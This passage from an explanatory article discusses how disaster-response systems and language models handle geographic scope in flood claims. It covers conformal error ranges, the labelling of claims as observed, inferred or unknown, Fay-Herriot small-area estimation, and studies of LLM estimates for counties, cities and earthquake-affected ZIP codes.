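If a levee broke in a block group, it also broke in the tract around it, so that claim stays true when the area is widened. Percentages may not. If 40% of a ZIP code is under water, it doesn't follow that 40% of the county is, and a manager who asked about the ZIP code gains little from an answer about the county. The system should instead keep the ZIP code and give a range. If the 18th smallest of 19 past errors was 38 percentage points, an estimate of 40% becomes a range from 2% to 78%. That range is nearly useless for planning, but it accurately reflects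 what the system can infer if past storms are a fair guide.

The guarantee depends on past storms being a fair guide, which is a big assumption. In a storm like Harvey, which flooded at least part of almost every area, claims of local flooding are nearly always right. A system calibrated on Harvey would be overconfident in a storm that hit only one side of a city. The guarantee is also an average over all questions. If 80% of them concern well-reported areas and the system is right about 98% of those, it can be right about only 60% of the rest and still reach 90% overall. Separate calibration for poorly reported areas would help, but those areas have the fewest known answers to calibrate on.

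A conformal guarantee limits how often answers are wrong, but it doesn't show where a claim came from. If a model gives a county figure for a ZIP code and the figure happens to fit, the answer counts as right. Each claim therefore still needs a separate check against its source.

### A bulletin, a post and a gauge

In another invented storm, the manager asks about one ZIP code and has three pieces of evidence. At 17:00, the county issued a bulletin about "flooding in several parts of the county". At 17:40, a resident posted that water had reached the doorsteps on two blocks of Alder Street, which is in the ZIP code. At 17:45, a gauge on Mill Creek, at the ZIP code's northern edge, showed water half a metre above flood stage, the level at which the creek starts to cause damage.

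Evidence that part of an area flooded also supports the claim that part of any larger area containing it flooded. For example, if Alder Street flooded, then so did part of its ZIP code and part of the county. If the evidence supports the claim that all of an area flooded, it supports the same claim about every smaller area inside it. The bulletin is about some parts of the county, so it supports no claim about a smaller area. A program could apply these rules using the shapes from the geocoding step, without asking a language model to judge.

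| Claim | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| County officials report flooding in several parts of the county | Observed | Bulletin, 17:00, whole county |
| A resident reports water at doorsteps on two blocks of Alder Street | Observed | Post, 17:40, two blocks |
| Mill Creek is half a metre above flood stage at the gauge | Observed | Gauge, 17:45, one point |
| Part of the ZIP code has flooded | Inferred | Follows from the post, if it is true |
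| Low ground beside the creek has probably flooded | Inferred | Gauge, plus a map of ground heights |
| Water has entered homes on Alder Street | Unknown | The post mentions only doorsteps |
| A given share of the ZIP code is under water | Unknown | No evidence covers the whole area |
| The southern half is dry | Unknown | Nobody has reported from there |

"Observed" here means that someone made the observation, not that it is correct. The post could be a joke or an old photograph, and the wording "a resident reports" allows for either. The first inferred claim is certain if the post is true, while the second depends on the shape of the ground.

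The model could use this table to write: "Part of this ZIP code has probably flooded. A resident reports water at doorsteps on two blocks of Alder Street, and Mill Creek is above flood stage at the northern edge. The county's bulletin does not mention this ZIP code. There are no reports from the southern half." This answer is longer than a percentage, but the manager can use it to decide where to send the drone.

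If the manager needs a number, the model can add one on a separate line and name the area it comes from: "About 20% of the county's land is under water. Without better evidence, that is a starting point for this ZIP code." The revised Houston prompt also separated local from regional evidence, ranking local reports first and regional tweets near the bottom, but its other rules undid that ranking.

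This sorting procedure, the use of precision codes in a language model's request, and the fifth group of claims are all proposals. The other steps have been tested, but on other tasks: finding affected places, matching shapes, forecasting firefighters, resisting false premises about a well-described area, and answering general factual questions. None of those tests measured whether a model given a county-wide report makes fewer unsupported claims about a ZIP code. A direct experiment would give a model the same bulletin with and without a label stating the area it covers, ask about many ZIP codes, and count the claims that present the county's situation as a local observation. It should include a misleading remark from the user, such as that the whole county is under water.

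### Areas that nobody reports from

The obvious objection to strict matching is that it gives no answer for the places with the least evidence. In the first hours after Hurricane Ida, a system limited to census tracts with their own flood reports would have left out 92% of New York's tracts. Because reporting rates differ so much between neighbourhoods, some neighbourhoods would have had far more of their tracts left out than others. If a dispatcher then sends help only to the tracts the system covers, strict matching does more harm than over-generalising.

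Högbladh notes that exact locations may be uncommon in conflict reports from some countries. Suppose two provinces each have 100 incidents, but coders can identify the town for 90 in the first province and only 40 in the second. An analyst who keeps only these incidents (code 1) will find the first province more than twice as violent, even though the two differ only in how precisely incidents were reported.

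Strict matching doesn't require blank answers, though the objection is right about their drawbacks. The rule limits what the system may present as observed. The system can still estimate flooding in a tract with no reports from the county's figure, the ground heights and conditions in neighbouring tracts, if it labels the result as an inference and gives a range. The manager can also act on "unknown". For example, the manager may have good reason to send the first drone to a low-lying tract with no reports beside a creek above flood stage, because nobody has looked there yet.

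A dispatcher may still read a blank area on the map as dry. The map should therefore give "unknown" its own colour, and a list of places to check should rank areas without reports alongside those with them. A trial with emergency staff would need to test whether busy people would use such a map well. Estimates for areas without reports have to come from a better source than a language model's guess.

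## Estimating a small area when local data are scarce

Statistical offices often have to publish figures for small areas, such as counties, where a national survey may have reached only a few households or none. Small-area estimation is a set of methods for combining the local data with data from a wider area. The Subcommittee on Small Area Estimation, a group of US federal statisticians, lists uses that include estimating state unemployment, county populations, hospital stays and cotton acreage.

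These methods use a regional figure in place of missing local evidence, as the model did in its answer about the flooded ZIP code. But the statistician states the assumption and calculates how far off the result is likely to be.

### The Fay-Herriot estimate

In 1979, Fay and Herriot estimated incomes in places with fewer than 1,000 residents. The 1970 census had income figures from only a sample of households in each place, so chance strongly affected the figures. Fay and Herriot combined them with predictions from other information, which *Reconciliation of Bayes and empirical Bayes interval estimation* (2025) identifies as housing data and tax records. The combined estimates had a smaller average error than either the sample figures or the county averages applied to each place. The Census Bureau adopted them for a programme that shared federal revenue with local governments.

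In its simplest form, the method is a weighted average:

estimate = *g* × local figure + (1 − *g*) × regional prediction

*g* = *A*/(*A* + *V*)

*A* is the between-area variance, which measures how much the areas' true values differ from the regional prediction. *V* is the sampling variance, the square of the local survey's standard error (the typical size of its chance error).

The weight *g* on the local figure is chosen to minimise the expected squared error. If the two sources of error are independent, giving the local figure weight *w* produces an expected squared error of *w*²*V* + (1 − *w*)²*A*. This is smallest when *wV* = (1 − *w*)*A*, so *g* = *A*/(*A* + *V*). The expected squared error is then *gV*, as Rao and Rao (2026) note in *Inferential Issues in Model-based Small Area Estimation*. Since *g* is below 1, the combined estimate is more accurate on average than the survey alone.

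Suppose that ZIP codes in a region have an average of 30% of their land flooded, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points. The true values for the seven Houston ZIP codes varied by about that much. With no local data, the estimate for any one ZIP code is 30%, and the range that should contain the true value 95% of the time is 30 ± 35, or roughly 0 to 65%. This is narrower than the 0 to 100% that the regional total alone would allow, because it also relies on the assumed standard deviation.

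Suppose a local survey finds 60% flooded, with a standard error of 12 points. Then *g* is 324/(324 + 144), or 0.69, and the estimate is 0.69 × 60 + 0.31 × 30, or about 51%. Its standard error is √(0.69 × 144), or about 10 points. The table shows how the answer changes with the survey's precision if the survey result stays at 60%.

| Standard error of the survey | *g* | Estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
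| No survey | 0 | 30% | 0 to 65% |
| 36 points | 0.20 | 36% | 4 to 68% |
| 12 points | 0.69 | 51% | 31 to 70% |
| 4 points | 0.95 | 59% | 51 to 66% |

The estimate in the first row is the regional figure, so a language model that answers "30%" for this ZIP code gives the same estimate as the statistician but leaves out the range.

The same arithmetic shows that the single "not flooded" tweet from Houston's ZIP code 77061 should have had little weight. If the tweet were treated as a survey of one randomly chosen spot, its standard error would be about 50 points, so *g* would be 324/(324 + 2,500), or 0.11. The tweet would then lower the estimate from the seven-case average of 48.9% to about 43%, but the model estimated 0.5%.

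The regional prediction can differ between areas. If low-lying ZIP codes flood more, a regression on ground height might predict 45% for this one. If true values typically differ from such predictions by only 10 points, the range without a survey is 25 to 65%.

### What the formula depends on

A statistician has to estimate the between-area variance from areas that have local data. Suppose surveys of many ZIP codes each have a standard error of 12 points, and their results have a variance of 468. Sampling error accounts for 144 of that, which leaves 324 for real differences between the areas, or a standard deviation of 18 points. A manager who has only county-wide reports can't do this calculation and would have to borrow a figure from past storms. Rao and Rao also note that estimating the variance and the regional prediction adds uncertainty, which shrinks as the number of areas grows.

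The local figure also has to be right on average over repeated samples, as *A Spatial Fay-Herriot Model* (2026) assumes. Posts from residents don't meet this condition, because people in flooded streets are more likely to post. A figure based on a thousand posts may have a tiny calculated standard error, so the formula would give it nearly all the weight despite its bias.

The ranges in the table assume that the areas' true values follow a bell curve, an assumption that floods can badly violate. In the earlier example of a county with eight submerged ZIP codes and 32 dry ones, the mean is 20% and the standard deviation is 40 points. Without local data, the range would be 0 to 98%, which still misses every submerged ZIP code. Statisticians often transform percentages before applying the method, but no routine transformation turns two separate groups into one bell curve.

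The basic method also handles unusual areas poorly. *Horseshoe Priors for Spatial Small Area Estimation* (2026) points out that the method doesn't distinguish a truly unusual area from one with a noisy survey, and pulls both towards the prediction by the same fraction. If 95% of a ZIP code is under water and a survey with a standard error of 12 points finds exactly that, the combined estimate is only 75%. The method reduces the average error over all areas, but a rescue service cares most about the extreme ones, so it should see the survey result as well as the combined estimate.

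### Poverty figures for every US county

The Census Bureau has used this approach since the 1990s in its Small Area Income and Poverty Estimates programme. CBER's *Small Area Income and Poverty Estimates*, a summary from a research centre at the University of Alabama, describes the early version. The Bureau predicted poverty from summaries of federal tax returns, participation in two benefit programmes, and the 1990 census, then combined the predictions with data from a national household survey. According to CBER, the combined figures are more precise than either the predictions or the survey data alone, and such models are the only practical way to produce consistent estimates for every state and county.

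Government programmes can use these figures in funding formulas, so errors can change how much money an area receives. The Bureau publishes a confidence interval with each county's estimate. It planned to evaluate the county figures before deciding whether to extend the method to smaller areas such as school districts.

Even with an uncertainty interval, these estimates are more useful for sharing out funds than for judging whether a local scheme worked. Two counties with identical tax, benefit and census records and no surveyed households would get the same estimate, even if one had hardship that the records missed. If one of them then started a scheme for people who appear in none of those records, its estimate wouldn't change, even if the scheme worked.

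### County statistics in a model's hidden states

A language model might improve on the regional prediction if it contains local information that its written answers don't show. Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025), in *Revealing economic facts*, looked for such information in hidden states, the numbers a model calculates internally as it processes text. They gave Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, unfinished sentences such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was". They recorded 4,096 numbers from one layer at the end of each sentence and fitted a linear regression to predict the official statistic from those numbers.

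In the first test, the regression was trained on counties in some states and tested on counties in others. The table shows rank correlations with the official figures, where 1 means the estimates put the counties in the same order as the official figures.

| Statistic for US counties | Hidden states | Written answer |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Mortgages at least 90 days overdue | 0.71 | 0.41 |
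| Businesses per 100,000 people | 0.68 | 0.03 |

The hidden states helped most with statistics that people rarely write about. Across all the datasets, 50 areas with known values were enough for the regression to be more accurate than the written answers on nearly every statistic.

For most statistics, the model's written answers clustered on a few values, but Buckmann and colleagues typically found several different answers within a state. This is evidence against the simplest form of regional substitution, in which the model gives each county its state's figure, although the differences may be little better than guesses.

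A model that reasons in writing came closer to what a statistician does. When asked about overdue mortgages in Atlantic County, New Jersey, it recalled a national average, put New Jersey somewhat higher, and wrote of the county that "maybe it's a bit higher than the state average". It started from a regional figure and adjusted it for the county, but did not calculate a weight or a range. Overall, the reasoning model was not consistently more accurate than the ordinary model it came from.

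Buckmann and colleagues then tried to estimate figures for smaller areas than those in their training data. They trained the regression only on the 50 states and Washington, D.C., and used it to estimate figures for the 3,142 counties. They did the same for Germany, from 38 government districts to 401 smaller ones, and for the European Union, from 244 regions to 1,165. They used two baselines, the model's written answer and a "naive" estimate that gives every small area the figure for its region.

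The regression beat the written answers on most statistics. Copying the regional figure worked well for many German statistics but did worse than both other methods on the US data. German government districts contain about 11 smaller districts on average, while American states contain about 62 counties, so a state's figure may describe its parts less well. The regression's estimates for county populations were worse than random with Llama models, but not with Microsoft's Phi. Someone using the method to estimate an unpublished statistic could not directly detect such a failure.

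The naive baseline can't distinguish between counties in the same state, so the regression's advantage over it probably reflects some information about differences within states. Buckmann and colleagues report a direct check of within-state accuracy only for the regression trained on counties, not for the one trained on states. In states with at least 50 counties, the county-trained regression usually ranked the counties more accurately than the written answers did, except by population.

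They also gave no ranges for individual estimates. A rank correlation depends only on the order of the figures, so a method could rank every county correctly while overestimating every unemployment rate by five percentage points.

### Refining estimates with neighbouring places

Statisticians also use the fact that nearby places tend to be alike. Rao and Rao describe models that use data from surveyed areas to estimate values for nearby areas with no survey data. *GeoSR* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models. A model first rates each place on a ten-point scale for a measure such as infant mortality. It is then given its own ratings for the ten nearest places and a few others, along with climate data, and either keeps or revises its rating. This repeats for several rounds.

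The social data covered infant mortality and economic output in 1,950 cities worldwide. For infant mortality, refining each model's first ratings raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's rank correlation with the true values from 0.445 to 0.747, but DeepSeek-V3's only from 0.820 to 0.834. Without the ten nearest places, GPT-3.5-Turbo reached only 0.645, so the neighbours accounted for about a third of its gain.

In a later version of the work, Gemini 3 Flash estimated the infant mortality figures themselves. Its first estimates had a mean absolute error of 6.93, which refinement lowered to 6.11. Kriging, a standard method that interpolates between measured places, had an error of 12.39 with only 100 known values, so most of the language model's advantage was already present in its first estimates.

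Kriging uses measurements from neighbouring places, whereas this method uses the model's own guesses about them. If the model's guesses are too high or too low across a whole country, those for neighbouring places will share the error and seem to confirm it. For instance, all the models tended to overestimate economic output in China, and their estimates were still too high after refinement. Accuracy also tended to peak after two or three rounds of refinement and then level off or fall slightly, and a user without the true values wouldn't know when to stop.

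Tang and colleagues tested the method across cities worldwide but did not report how well it ranks cities within one country or neighbourhoods within a city. Infant mortality differs greatly between countries, so giving every city its country's figure might score well on the same test. Within a city, pulling each neighbourhood's estimate towards those of the surrounding neighbourhoods could make a map too smooth, as GPT-5.4's income maps already seemed to be. The method also gives no range for its estimates.

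### Simulated earthquake reports by ZIP code

*LLMs as World Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested estimates for ZIP codes around two Californian earthquakes, Napa in 2014 and Ridgecrest in 2019. Residents can tell the US Geological Survey what they felt in an earthquake, and the agency converts their reports into a level on a twelve-point intensity scale. At level 4, dishes rattle and many people indoors notice the shaking. At level 6, everyone feels it and some plaster falls.

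The researchers picked 50 random points in each ZIP code. For each point, they gave a model the earthquake's magnitude and depth, the distance to its centre, and details of the ground, buildings and residents, usually with a street photograph. The model estimated the intensity at each point, and the researchers averaged the 50 estimates to get one for the ZIP code.

The paper's abstract gives a correlation of 0.88 and an error of 0.77 levels "at the zip code level". In the detailed results, both figures are for counties and come from different models and different earthquakes. The best ZIP code correlations were 0.77 for Napa and 0.75 for Ridgecrest, both from GPT-4o. The lowest errors in the main results were 1.59 levels for Napa and 0.92 for Ridgecrest. These are root mean square errors, which give large errors more weight than mean absolute errors do.

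Li and colleagues compared the language models with ShakeMap, which uses recordings from seismic stations after an earthquake. ShakeMap's errors were 1.08 and 0.72 levels, lower than the simulation's in both cases. The researchers also trained conventional statistical models on Napa and tested them on Ridgecrest. The best of these had an error of 0.99 levels, almost as low as the best language model's, but its estimates had a correlation of only 0.12 with the reports. A model can therefore have an error of about one level even when its estimates give almost no indication of which ZIP codes shook harder.

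In 22 of the 23 cities listed for the Ridgecrest earthquake, residents' reports averaged between 3 and 4.67. Answering "4" for every city would give a mean absolute error of 0.29 levels, compared with 0.36 for Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the most accurate language model on this list. But that answer would be three levels too low for the town of Ridgecrest, beside the earthquake's centre, where the model was off by half a level.

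For Napa, the models' estimates were too close together. Average reports ranged from 2.5 in Sunnyvale to 7.6 in the city of Napa, but GPT-4.1-mini's estimates for the 20 listed cities ranged only from 5.3 to 6.9. It estimated 6.4 for San Francisco, where residents reported an average of 3.8. The Cook County population estimates were similarly pulled towards a typical value, but for Napa the typical value was itself too high.

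This study compares small areas within the region of a single earthquake, unlike the study of world cities. Much of the variation between these areas depends on distance from the earthquake's centre, which the prompt supplied. The models' estimates followed distance and depended little on ground conditions, so the results provide little evidence about neighbouring ZIP codes at the same distance. Li and colleagues also chose the 100 ZIP codes with the most reports for each earthquake, which leaves out the places where local data are scarcest. They reported no uncertainty for the estimates.

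### Putting a language model's figure into the formula

The Fay-Herriot method could supply the missing ranges. Rao and Rao describe a 2024 approach by Beaumont and colleagues that uses predictions from a random forest, a machine-learning method, as the explanatory variable in a Fay-Herriot model. A language model's estimates could replace those predictions.

An agency would ask the model about every ZIP code, survey some of them, and fit a regression that predicts the survey results from the model's figures. If those figures contain no local information, the regression predicts the regional mean everywhere, and the true values still differ from the predictions by 18 points. If the figures are useful, that difference might drop to 12 points, and the range for an unsurveyed ZIP code would shrink from 35 points either side of the estimate to 24. The agency would calculate this range by comparing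 predictions with survey results, without using the language model's stated confidence.

None of the three language-model studies tried this. As with the conformal method, the surveys would need to include districts that send few reports, or the ranges for those districts would probably be too narrow.
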